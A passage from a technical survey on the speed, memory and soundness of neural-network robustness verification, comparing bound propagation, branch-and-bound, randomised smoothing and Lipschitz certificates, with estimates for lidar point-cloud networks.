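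These results allow a rough estimate for lidar. If GPUPoly skipped nothing on the small MNIST network, it completed about 250 billion multiplications per second for each set of bounds. At that rate, the 9.4 trillion multiplications that backsubstitution needs for a PointNet and a 100,000-point scan would take about 38 seconds. If GPUPoly skipped some, its real rate was lower and backsubstitution would take longer. It could be much faster on a newer GPU or for a PointNet with mostly settled neurons.

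*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) compares one zonotope-based verifier on a laptop's CPU and GPU, which comes closer to isolating the effect of hardware. On the GPU, the longest proof for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks fell from 40.1 to 6.9 seconds, and the longest for a set of sentence classifiers fell from 14.7 to 1.5 seconds. These speedups of about 6 and 10 times still include the effect of batching, because the CPU handled one subproblem at a time and the GPU handled 1,024. A batch of 128 gave most of the gain, with longest times of 7.3 and 2.0 seconds.

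### CROWN-IBP's microseconds

To save computation, CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden neurons and backsubstitution only for the output. Müller and colleagues ran it on the same V100. The next table shows how many correctly classified images each method proved robust, with the median time per image. Two of the networks were trained with CROWN-IBP's bounds.

| Network | Training | Images | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
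|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 dense layers of 500 | Ordinary | 9,844 | 0 in 0.13 ms | 7,291 in 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, 88,000 neurons | Ordinary | 9,901 | 0 in 0.30 ms | 8,885 in 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 neurons | DiffAI | 4,599 | 1,654 in 0.32 ms | 2,650 in 0.73 ms |
| CIFAR-10, 230,000 neurons | CROWN-IBP | 4,540 | 3,289 in 0.27 ms | 3,298 in 3.83 ms |
| MNIST, 176,000 neurons | CROWN-IBP | 9,820 | 9,332 in 0.19 ms | 9,338 in 2.92 ms |

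On the first network, CROWN-IBP finished in 130 microseconds but proved none of the 9,844 cases. On the networks trained with its own bounds, it proved almost as many cases as GPUPoly and was about 15 times faster.

The microsecond times probably reflect throughput. The public CROWN-IBP code processes images in batches, so 130 microseconds is likely one image's share of a batch, and an image processed alone could take longer. Müller and colleagues had to write their own version for residual networks, without batching and other optimisations. It took 26 seconds per image on the provably trained ResNet18, where GPUPoly took 16.9 milliseconds, but the gap is due more to the missing optimisations than to the method.

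### Rounding and the meaning of a fast proof

Computers round almost every result, so the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit arithmetic (single precision), 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. GPUs divide long sums among many threads, so the order can differ between devices and even between runs.

Rounding can affect a proof by making the verifier's bounds slightly too tight or by making the deployed network's output differ from the exact mathematical result. GPUPoly guards against the first problem by storing every coefficient as an interval and rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. For the second, it widens each product by one more representable number in both directions. Müller and colleagues report that these measures together double the memory and more than double the number of operations.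 They also rule out standard matrix libraries, which do not round this way.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how many proofs GPUPoly loses by allowing for rounding on five image classifiers. In double precision (64-bit), it lost none. In single precision (32-bit), it lost almost all of them on four of the five networks. On CIFAR-10, for example, the share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.3% to 0.02%. The allowance widens the intervals a little at each step, and the widening compounds as GPUPoly works back through the layers.

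Switching to double precision does not fully solve the problem, because GPUPoly's double-precision certificate applies to a network that also runs in double precision, and most deployed networks use single precision or less. Murray therefore kept the double-precision analysis but widened each product by the larger single-precision error. The CIFAR-10 figure was then 3.0%, which still undercounts the rounding because it omits the network's single-precision additions. The five networks had been trained for a different method, Murray's own, so the losses may be smaller on other networks.

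Many fast verifiers do not account for rounding error. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA among those that assume exact real arithmetic, and CROWN-IBP does the same. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested covers every order and precision of arithmetic that a deployed network may use. Rounding errors are usually tiny in ordinary networks. Murray searched three such networks for images that break real-arithmetic certificates at standard perturbation sizes, and found none. But a real-arithmetic certificate does not itself show that the rounding error is small.

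### Memory on two GPUs

A second GPU can help in two ways when a proof does not fit on one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested both in June 2026, using the software behind α,β-CROWN on two Nvidia A40 GPUs with 48 GB each. They measured memory use but did not measure speed.

The first method, tensor parallelism, splits the weights and the verifier's coefficient matrices between two GPUs, so each does half of every multiplication. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. With only one hidden layer, the bounds matched those from a single GPU up to rounding. In deeper networks, computing exact ranges for some hidden neurons would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step of backsubstitution, so the implementation uses IBP for those ranges, which loosens the bounds.

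The second method divides only the stored weights. Just before the verifier needs a layer, the GPUs send each other the missing pieces, then delete them after use. Every GPU still does the same arithmetic as before, so the bounds are identical to the last bit, but this method doesn't speed up the calculation either. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on dense networks at least 4,096 neurons wide. The saving is below half because each GPU still holds complete coefficient matrices, and adding more GPUs would have diminishing returns for the same reason.

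During a branch-and-bound search, the network's weights take up little of the memory. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound, and it stores separate slopes for each neuron, each output property and each branch in the batch. In a run that processed 4,096 branches at a time on a small MNIST network, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights between two GPUs raised peak memory from 1,537 to 1,541 MB per GPU, because the exchange between the GPUs requires extra buffers.

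An earlier version of this test showed a 27-fold advantage for two GPUs, but the two runs did different amounts of work. The single-GPU run enlarged its batches automatically and discarded some branches early. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had switched these features off in the two-GPU run to keep the GPUs synchronised. The advantage disappeared once both runs used the same fixed batch size and processed the same 49,888 subproblems.

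The imbalance is more extreme in a lidar network. PointNet's 0.8 million weights take only about 3 MB, so dividing them would save little memory. Storing a separate slope for each of the 134 million neurons before pooling, for each of nine competing classes, would take 4.8 GB per branch, so a 48 GB GPU could hold at most nine branches. Storing slopes only for unstable neurons would take less memory.

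Dividing the points among the GPUs would make more sense. Before pooling, each neuron depends on a single point, so each GPU could compute bounds for its own share of the scan without losing precision, and exchange data only from the pooling layer onward. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not test this.

### When more processors stop helping

If a fraction s of a program's run time cannot be divided, p cores can make it at most

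1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

times faster. With s = 5%, 32 cores give a factor of at most 12.5, and 64 cores only 15.4.

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) describes an exact method that represents each ReLU's two states with a binary variable and uses a commercial solver to search the combinations on several threads. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, adding threads shortened the run time considerably up to 32, but going from 32 to 64 brought no improvement in many cases. Larger problems, including one with 400 hidden neurons, kept benefiting from extra threads for longer. Cheng and colleagues suspect that extra threads have nothing useful to do when a problem is easy enough.

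Dividing the problem better can also help more than adding hardware. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) verified three control systems whose input regions are not boxes. Standard verifiers enclose such a region in a box and maximise the linear bound over that box. Fit-LRP instead solves a few small linear programmes to maximise the bound over the region itself.

In the spacecraft example, the region has an octagonal cross-section, and a certain function must stay negative throughout it. The linear bound reaches +23.1 at a corner of the box outside the octagon, so the box-based method has to split the region. Within the octagon, the bound never exceeds −0.82, and Fit-LRP finishes without splitting.

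The table compares three runs. In the first, α,β-CROWN searched the whole input space on a GPU. In the second, it handled one region at a time on a single CPU core. The third used Fit-LRP with a simple search, also one region at a time on a single core.

| System | Inputs | GPU, whole space | One core, by region | One core, Fit-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 4 | 7.5 s | 6.6 s | 3.0 s |
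| Robot arm | 4 | 27,205 s | 9,701 s | 8,253 s |
| Epidemic control | 8 | 25,665 s | 6,078 s | 4,178 s |

Fit-LRP on one core was 2.5 to 6.1 times faster than the GPU. Yarbrough and colleagues acknowledge that on the two larger systems, most of that gain came from treating the regions separately. For the robot arm, this alone made one core 2.8 times faster than the GPU, and Fit-LRP raised the factor to 3.3. On the epidemic problem, the GPU processed 127 million branches, while Fit-LRP needed about 38,000. Part of the function also has a simple exact form within each region, whereas the GPU had to approximate that part over the whole space.

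Work on separate regions also divides well among cores. With 64 cores, the epidemic proof took 81 seconds, about 52 times faster than with one. The problem has 2,710 independent regions, and the slowest took less than five seconds, so the cores stayed busy almost until the end.

The range of a scan's rotation can be divided in the same way. Splitting rotations of up to 20° in either direction into 2° steps gives 20 independent proofs, one for each of 20 processors. Fit-LRP's linear programmes would add nothing here, because the range of a single angle is already a one-dimensional box. They could help if the input set linked several parameters, such as by limiting the combined size of a rotation and a shift.

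### What a fair timing must state

Two run times are comparable only if the reports of them include the following:

- **The stages timed, and any one-off preparation.** Murray's method takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop CPU, and GPUPoly takes 104 to 631 milliseconds on an A10 GPU. Murray's times leave out a preparation step of 5 to 91 seconds per network. Spread over a whole test set, this adds at most 4.8 milliseconds per image, but someone who needs a single proof has to wait for all of it.
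- **The hardware, the number of threads and the precision of the arithmetic.** Koller and colleagues compared their tool with competition results from servers with a 24 GB GPU. They ran their own tests on a weaker laptop, so that better hardware could not explain a good result.
- **The input set, the network's training and the number of proofs that succeeded.** Without these, a method that proves nothing can look like the fastest.
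- **The cases behind the average.** A faster program often solves hard cases on which a slower one runs out of time, and including them raises its average. Koller and colleagues therefore compared times only on cases that every setting had solved. This hides the timeouts, so they also gave the share solved, which rose from 83.1% on the CPU to 89.2% on the GPU for the sentence classifiers.
- **The batch size, and whether the time is one input's latency or its share of a batch.**
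- **The slowest cases as well as the median.**
- **The number of branches processed,** if the method searches.
- **For lidar, the number of points that enter the network and the number of free parameters.**

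## Why exact proofs and input splitting stop at small inputs

Each additional undecided neuron or split input can double a complete verifier's running time, so a processor a thousand times faster may handle only about ten more neurons or inputs in the same time. Bound propagation avoids this growth because it can return "unknown", whereas a complete verifier has to reach an answer.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

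A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given a short piece of evidence. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given box is in NP. The evidence is a list of which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off. With that list fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear programme can find the counterexample.

The problem is also NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark that does this for 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for v variables satisfies c clauses, such as "p or q or not r". The benchmark's networks have v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons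 and two outputs. The following weights give a network of that size:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- For the clause "p or q or not r", one neuron computes max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- For each variable, two neurons compute p and max(0, 2p − 1). Their difference is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these differences.

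A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. Without the second condition, setting every input to one half would satisfy any clause. A verifier that rules out a counterexample has proved that no assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

Unless P equals NP, then, no algorithm can be fast on every ReLU network, but this limit concerns only the worst case. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools solved all 100 of these instances, which had up to 100 variables. A fourth, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs. Some problems in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision benchmark, originally took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each.

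Exact proofs can work on small inputs partly because most on/off patterns of the neurons never occur. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) studies a robot that moves on a plane among known obstacles and steers with a network that reads a planar lidar. Inside one small region of the plane, a network with 32 neurons had only 11 possible patterns out of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. In that region, the entire lidar image is a linear function of the robot's two position coordinates. Each neuron in the first hidden layer therefore switches along a straight line, and 32 lines can cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. With 300,000 free coordinates, 32 neurons could show all 4.3 billion patterns.

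### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound:

1. Bound the output over the whole input set.
2. If the bound proves the property, close this part of the problem. If a trial input violates the property, stop and report the counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the part in two and repeat the procedure on each half.

The property is proved once no part remains open.

A verifier can split in two ways. Input splitting halves the range of one input value, which narrows the ranges of the neurons that depend on it. Neuron splitting picks an unstable ReLU and assumes its input is positive in one branch and negative in the other. The ReLU is then linear in each branch, but the verifier loses much of the benefit unless it uses the assumption when it computes the bounds. In the obstacle classifier from the first section, the two kinds of split coincide because the unstable neuron's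 input is x itself. In a larger network, a neuron's input usually changes sign along a surface that cuts across the ranges of many network inputs.

Neuron splitting needs at most 2ᵏ branches for k unstable neurons. Input splitting has no such limit but often finishes sooner when there are few inputs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

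The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more of them. The function and the property stay the same, but the proof becomes harder. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 77.7% of the benchmark's instances.

Better search gives a modest speedup. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) adds a step to α,β-CROWN that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a branch. On one family of control problems, this reduced the running time by more than half, which allows about one more level of splitting in the same time.

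A PointNet that reads a scan of 100,000 points has about 134 million neurons before pooling. If one in a thousand were unstable, there could be up to 2¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ branches. An exact method also has to consider which point supplies each maximum in max pooling. With only two candidates for each of the 1,024 features, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, or about 10³⁰⁸. Most of these cannot occur if all the points rotate by the same angle, but the verifier still has to rule them out.

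### Splitting angles and splitting coordinates

Rotations of up to 60° in either direction span 120°, so splitting that range into 2° steps gives 60 parts for one axis and 60³ = 216,000 for three. The table uses 56 seconds per part, the shortest time Lorenz and colleagues measured for bounding the network on a 64-point cloud.

| Axes of rotation | Parts | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 minutes |
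| 2 | 3,600 | 56 hours |
| 3 | 216,000 | 140 days |

The parts are independent, so 1,000 processors could finish the three-axis case in under four hours. Narrower steps are also practical for a single axis. Steps of 1° give 120 parts and cut the error in the linear bounds on the coordinates to about a quarter. For three axes, the same steps give 1.7 million parts.

A 100,000-point scan has 300,000 coordinates. If each can vary separately, halving every range once gives 2^300,000 parts, a number with about 90,000 digits. A branch-and-bound search does not have to split every coordinate, but splitting only a few barely narrows the bounds on the output. If all coordinates contribute equally to the width of those bounds, halving one coordinate's range narrows them by one part in 600,000. Splitting 30 coordinates creates about a billion parts, and the bounds on each are only 0.005% narrower than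 the original bounds.

### A racing car steered by lidar

Published attempts at exact or near-exact proofs with lidar mostly concern closed-loop control, where a proof covers a vehicle's path over time. The vehicle's position determines the scan, the network turns the scan into a steering command, and the command changes the position. The free parameters are the few numbers that describe the vehicle's starting state, regardless of how many rays the lidar has.

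Ivanov and colleagues considered seven seconds of driving, with ten steering commands per second. The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range across a corridor and takes a right-hand turn. They cut the starting range into 0.5 cm parts, and into smaller ones if the proof failed. Their controllers had two hidden layers and were trained with one of two algorithms, DDPG or TD3. The table covers the controllers whose proofs succeeded, except that two parts of the 41-ray case were unfinished. Times are averages per part on one processor core, and "paths" is the average number of separate cases the verifier had to follow.

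| Training and layer width | Rays | Parts | Network time | Total time | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 21 | 100 | 347–355 s | 4,122–4,126 s | 1.15–1.32 |
| TD3, 64 | 21 | 40 | 553–853 s | 4,731–8,641 s | 2.20–2.83 |
| TD3, 128 | 21 | 40 | 197–355 s | 3,760–5,954 s | 1.60–1.78 |
| TD3, 64 | 41 | 100 | 634 s | 11,915 s | 2.19 |

The proof for 41 rays, less than 4% of the sensor's 1,081, took about two weeks of processor time. With 61 rays, parts of 0.1 cm were still unfinished after ten hours each.

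Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difficulty to rays that might hit different walls. If the car's position and heading are slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner could reach either of two walls, and each wall has its own distance formula. The verifier has to follow both cases for each such ray, so r uncertain rays could produce 2ʳ combinations, which is why they describe the growth as exponential in the number of rays.

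Their measurements are too few to confirm exponential growth, but they suggest that the network did not cause the extra time. The 41-ray controller took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long in total as 21-ray controllers of the same shape, but its network time was within the range for those controllers. The number of paths did not rise, so much of the extra time must have gone into computing more distances along each path.

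Distances are also hard to bound when a ray runs nearly parallel to a wall. The distance along the ray is d/cos φ, where d is the perpendicular distance to the wall and φ is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. For a wall 0.75 metres away, turning the ray from 80° to 81° changes the distance by 48 centimetres, compared with about 0.1 millimetres when turning it from 0° to 1°.

How a network was trained mattered more than its size. With 21 rays, the verifier failed on all three DDPG controllers of width 128, but two of the three TD3 controllers of the same width were among the quickest to verify.

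### Counting the regions

The number of consistent cases grows much more slowly than 2ʳ, where r is the number of uncertain rays. Rays fan out in order, so the uncertain rays on one side of a corner all hit one wall, and those on the other side all hit the other wall. One corner with r uncertain rays therefore has r + 1 consistent cases.

Sun and colleagues used such geometry to divide the robot's workspace into regions within which each laser always hits the same edge of an obstacle or wall. The table gives their results for obstacles and walls with 12 corners in total.

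| Lasers | Regions | Time to compute the regions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 0.03 s |
| 38 | 2,418 | 0.54 s |
| 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 s |
| 218 | 76,337 | 37 s |
| 298 | 142,487 | 87 s |

The number of regions closely follows the square of the number of lasers, although they describe this growth as exponential too. From 38 to 298 lasers, a 7.8-fold increase, the number of regions rises 59-fold. The geometry also implies a square law, because each laser-corner pair adds one dividing line, and the number of pieces that lines cut from a plane grows at most with the square of the number of lines. At that rate, 1,081 rays would give about 1.9 million regions.

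These counts assume for simplicity that the lidar always faces the same way. In Ivanov and colleagues' study, the car turns, so its heading is a third dimension to divide.

Computing the regions takes less time than the next step, analysing the network in each one. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, finding the possible on/off patterns took 54 to 216 seconds per region in the eight regions that Sun and colleagues report. At that rate, 142,487 regions would take three months to a year on one processor, although smaller regions should be quicker. The verifier must also check which regions the robot can move between. There are 20 billion ordered pairs of regions, so the method first tests groups of regions and checks individual ones only where necessary.

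Verification time also grows with the network, and depth matters more than the number of neurons. In a fixed region, verifying a network with about 100 neurons took 43 seconds with one hidden layer and 293 seconds with two. With 62 neurons, the time rose from 53 seconds with two hidden layers to 12,620 seconds (about three and a half hours) with three.

### Adding realistic sensor noise

A proof about a simulated lidar may not hold for a real one. For example, a reflected ray can make a wall look like open space. In a real corridor, one of the controllers that Ivanov and colleagues had verified drove safely in nine of ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, but in none of ten with them uncovered.

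In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues therefore added such faults to the model. They trained one network to predict which rays would fail at a given position and another to clean up the scan before it reached the controller. They kept the scan at 21 rays and used one of the earlier TD3 controllers.

They cut the 20 cm starting range into intervals of 0.025 mm, a quarter the thickness of a sheet of paper. If a proof took longer than 24 hours, they divided the interval again, down to 0.001 mm in the worst case. They verified 8,236 intervals, which took an average of 10,733 seconds each. The total was 2.8 years of processor time, about 270 times as much as the earlier proof for the same controller.

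The number of rays had not changed, so the additional time came from the noise model. When the verifier cannot determine whether a ray fails, it must analyze both cases, and the average number of branches rose to 6.9. The networks' share of the time also rose, from about 10% in 2019 to 42%.

### What complete verifiers can solve

The annual competition is the broadest test of what complete verifiers can do with a network on its own. In 2025 it had 25 scored benchmarks, whose proposers set a time limit for each instance, such as 20 seconds for sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 images. Each benchmark could take at most six hours in total. The table shows some of the results for α,β-CROWN, which ran on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

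| Benchmark | Input values | Weights | Proved | Counter-examples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | up to 67 million | 15 | 17 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 5 | up to 68 million | 9 | 12 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | up to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | up to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
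| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 | about 150,000 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 100% |

In seven benchmarks, every instance had at most six input values. α,β-CROWN solved all 430 of these instances, including those with tens of millions of weights. Its results were mixed on image benchmarks with thousands of inputs. The proposers had made those benchmarks harder by removing images that a single pass of CROWN or a similar method could verify.

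VGGNet16 has more input values than the average nuScenes scan, so a large input does not rule out a proof. But its instances allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528, and a proof for many pixels is much easier when each may change only slightly. The aerospace benchmark has the largest inputs, and all six of its answers are counterexamples. A counterexample is a single bad input, so these results are not evidence that a verifier can complete a proof at that size.

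Some reported proofs were also wrong. In a benchmark where every instance has a hidden counterexample, CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples.

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July. Ladner and colleagues say it aimed to compare the scalability and speed of methods. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate competition for networks in control loops.

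None of the networks that Kaulen and colleagues describe takes lidar scans or point clouds as input. The closest benchmark is MetaRoom, whose images of indoor scenes are projections of a dense point cloud. The camera moves or turns slightly, which changes only one parameter, but the benchmark gives the verifier a separate range for each of the 5,376 pixel values. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. The rotations are tiny, for example 0.00025° in either direction, so covering a 2° step would take 4,000 such proofs.

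## Certificates from sampling and from Lipschitz bounds

Some methods produce a certificate without bounding each neuron for each scan. Randomised smoothing runs the network many times on noisy copies of the input and counts how often it gives each answer. Lipschitz methods compute, once per network, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Both work at sizes too large for linear relaxation, but they prove different guarantees.

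### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) define it as

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise.

The noise has the same standard deviation σ for every input value and is independent between values. Suppose f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that g's answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

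R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 about 2. The size of a change is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The formula holds because moving the input only shifts the noise distribution, which still overlaps heavily with the original. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the two classes, and moving by R makes them equally likely under the noise.

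A program cannot compute p_A exactly, so it counts votes over n noisy samples and uses a lower confidence bound, which is wrong with probability at most α. The bound stays below 1 even when all the votes agree, so the sample count limits the radius. The table uses α = 0.001 and sets p_B to 1 − p_A.

| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
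| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 4.83σ |

Raising the number of samples from 100,000 to ten million increases the radius by only about a quarter. A larger σ increases the radius directly, but f then has to classify noisier inputs and makes more mistakes.

Sampling takes n forward passes. At 10 ms each, 100,000 samples run one at a time take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The samples are independent, so a GPU can process them in batches, but the speedup depends on how much of the GPU's capacity a single pass already uses. A GPU that does 10 trillion multiplications per second needs at least 1.5 ms for a PointNet pass over a 100,000-point scan, so batching could cut the 17 minutes to about two and a half at best. For a small image, most of the 10 ms may be the fixed time needed to start each operation, and batching could then help far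 more.

Together, the 100,000 passes need about 160 times as many multiplications as full backsubstitution for the same network and scan. But smoothing works with any network, including designs that no verifier can bound, and runs on ordinary inference code.

The certificate covers only g, so a car that relies on it must use g, rather than f, for its predictions, and each prediction takes many passes. Súkeník and colleagues also note that smoothing shrinks the regions of compact classes and enlarges others, so accuracy can fall much more for some classes than for others.

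### Voting over small samples of a cloud

Gaussian smoothing needs a fixed number of points, so it cannot certify against an attacker who adds or deletes points. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) instead draws 10,000 random subsets of 16 points each from a 2,048-point cloud, classifies each subset and takes a majority vote.

If an attacker modifies r of n points, the share of k-point subsets that contain a modified point is

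1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. Each affected subset may switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead must exceed twice this share. For 30 modified points the share is 21%, and the lead must exceed 42 percentage points. On ModelNet40, PointGuard classified 69.7% of objects correctly with a certificate for any change to 30 points. When the attacker deleted 50, 100 or 150 points, the figures were 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%.

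Gaussian smoothing scored 0% in the 30-point test, but the conversion between the two guarantees made this almost inevitable. The comparison lets a modified point move anywhere in a cube with a diagonal of 3.46. With the σ of 0.5 that Liu, Jia and Gong used, 100,000 unanimous samples give a radius of only 1.9, too small to cover even one modified point. PointGuard's certificate, however, doesn't help when every point moves slightly, as in a rotation.

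The computation PointGuard needs hardly depends on the size of the cloud. Its 10,000 passes use 16 points each, or 160,000 in total, which is fewer than two passes over a full scan would use. With unanimous votes, it could certify changes to about 4.2% of the points, or 86 out of 2,048 and about 4,200 out of 100,000. However, 16 points from a street scene cannot show where the pedestrians are, so the method suits objects that an earlier step has already cut out of the scan. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* describes a voting method, also for single objects, that needs only 32 sub-clouds of 128 points. It certified more than Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 at every size of change tested.

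### Smoothing for segmentation and detection

A segmentation network labels every pixel or point, so certification requires a separate vote for each one. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the standard method, SegCertify, which Fischer, Baader and Vechev introduced in 2021. SegCertify keeps a pixel's label if the top class's probability exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Every label it keeps is stable within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(τ).

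With a 0.1% chance of error per label, about 100 of 100,000 labels could be wrong. SegCertify limits the chance of any error in the whole image. This takes more samples, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the label count. For τ = 0.75, a single label needs at least 25 unanimous votes, and 100,000 labels need at least 65 each.

More precise certificates can take far more samples. LocalizedLP, a later method, used 153,600 samples and 1,204 seconds per street image, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025).

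In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) replace the vote with a median for detectors that combine a camera with lidar. They add noise to the image and the point cloud, and take the median of each output number, such as a box's width or its confidence score. In a driving simulator, they certified detection of a car ahead that turns by up to 30° either way. They divided the 60° range into 600 intervals and drew 1,000 noisy samples for each, which required 600,000 passes. At 10 ms per pass, that would take 100 minutes without batching.

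The table gives the certified share of 62 scenarios. "Found" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "placed" means the predicted and true boxes share more than half of their combined volume. Without rotation or noise, all four detectors scored 100% on both.

| Detector | Sensors | Found, ±10° | Placed, ±10° | Found, ±30° | Placed, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% |
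| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The certified scores of 0% have different causes. The smoothed SECOND detector also scored 0% for confidence when Huang and colleagues searched for the worst angle, so the detector itself failed. FocalsConv kept its boxes in place in every such search at ±10°, so its certified score of 0% there comes from a loose certificate.

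The results hold with 95% confidence if, within each small interval of angles, the two end angles produce the largest difference in the sensor data. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption on sampled images but did not prove it.

### Lipschitz bounds

A network f has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose the two highest class scores differ by a margin m. If the vector of scores moves by a distance d, the margin shrinks by at most √2 · d, which happens when the top score falls by d/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount. The class therefore cannot change within the radius

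R = m/(√2 · L).

Finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard, but an upper bound is enough. A dense layer multiplies distances by at most the operator norm of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never increases them, so the product of the layers' norms is a valid L. That product depends only on the weights, so it needs computing only once per model. Each new input then needs one ordinary forward pass, a subtraction and a comparison.

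The bound on the Lipschitz constant can be loose. In the obstacle classifier from the first section, both layers have norm √2, so L = 2. The output at the recorded value is 1.5, and with a single output the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75. This is less than the required radius of 1, even though the output is positive for every x. The classifier's true Lipschitz constant is 1, which would give a radius of 1.5. The overestimate multiplies with each layer, so these methods usually need networks trained to keep the constant small.

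Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof, after finding errors in an earlier one by Leino and colleagues. When they rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier in a way that left its behaviour essentially unchanged, the earlier program certified nearly all of the 10,000 test images. They then found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. The earlier program also estimated operator norms with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below and so can give an unsound bound, whereas the new certifier approaches it from above.

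Certifying an output takes about 8 ms, whatever the size of the model. This includes reading and printing text but not the forward pass that computes the class scores. Preparation took 20 minutes for a clothing classifier with 12 hidden layers and hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The clothing classifier was correct and certified on 79.5% of test images for a radius of 0.25. The CIFAR-10 network reached 36.0% for a radius of 0.141, with an accuracy of 57.7%.

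The certifier's preparation step could be a serious obstacle for a dense network on raw scans, because it multiplies each weight matrix by its transpose. For a first layer with 300,000 inputs, the product has 90 billion entries. For PointNet's first layer, which all points share, the product is only 3 by 3. But the certifier currently can't handle PointNet, because it supports only dense ReLU networks without bias terms.

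### Certified segmentation in a tenth of a second

Massena and colleagues built a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a segmentation network. They compared it with SegCertify on street images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using an A100 GPU. Certified accuracy here is the share of pixels guaranteed to keep the correct label, and abstentions count as errors.

| Radius | Method | Passes | Time per image | Certified accuracy |
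|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.5% |
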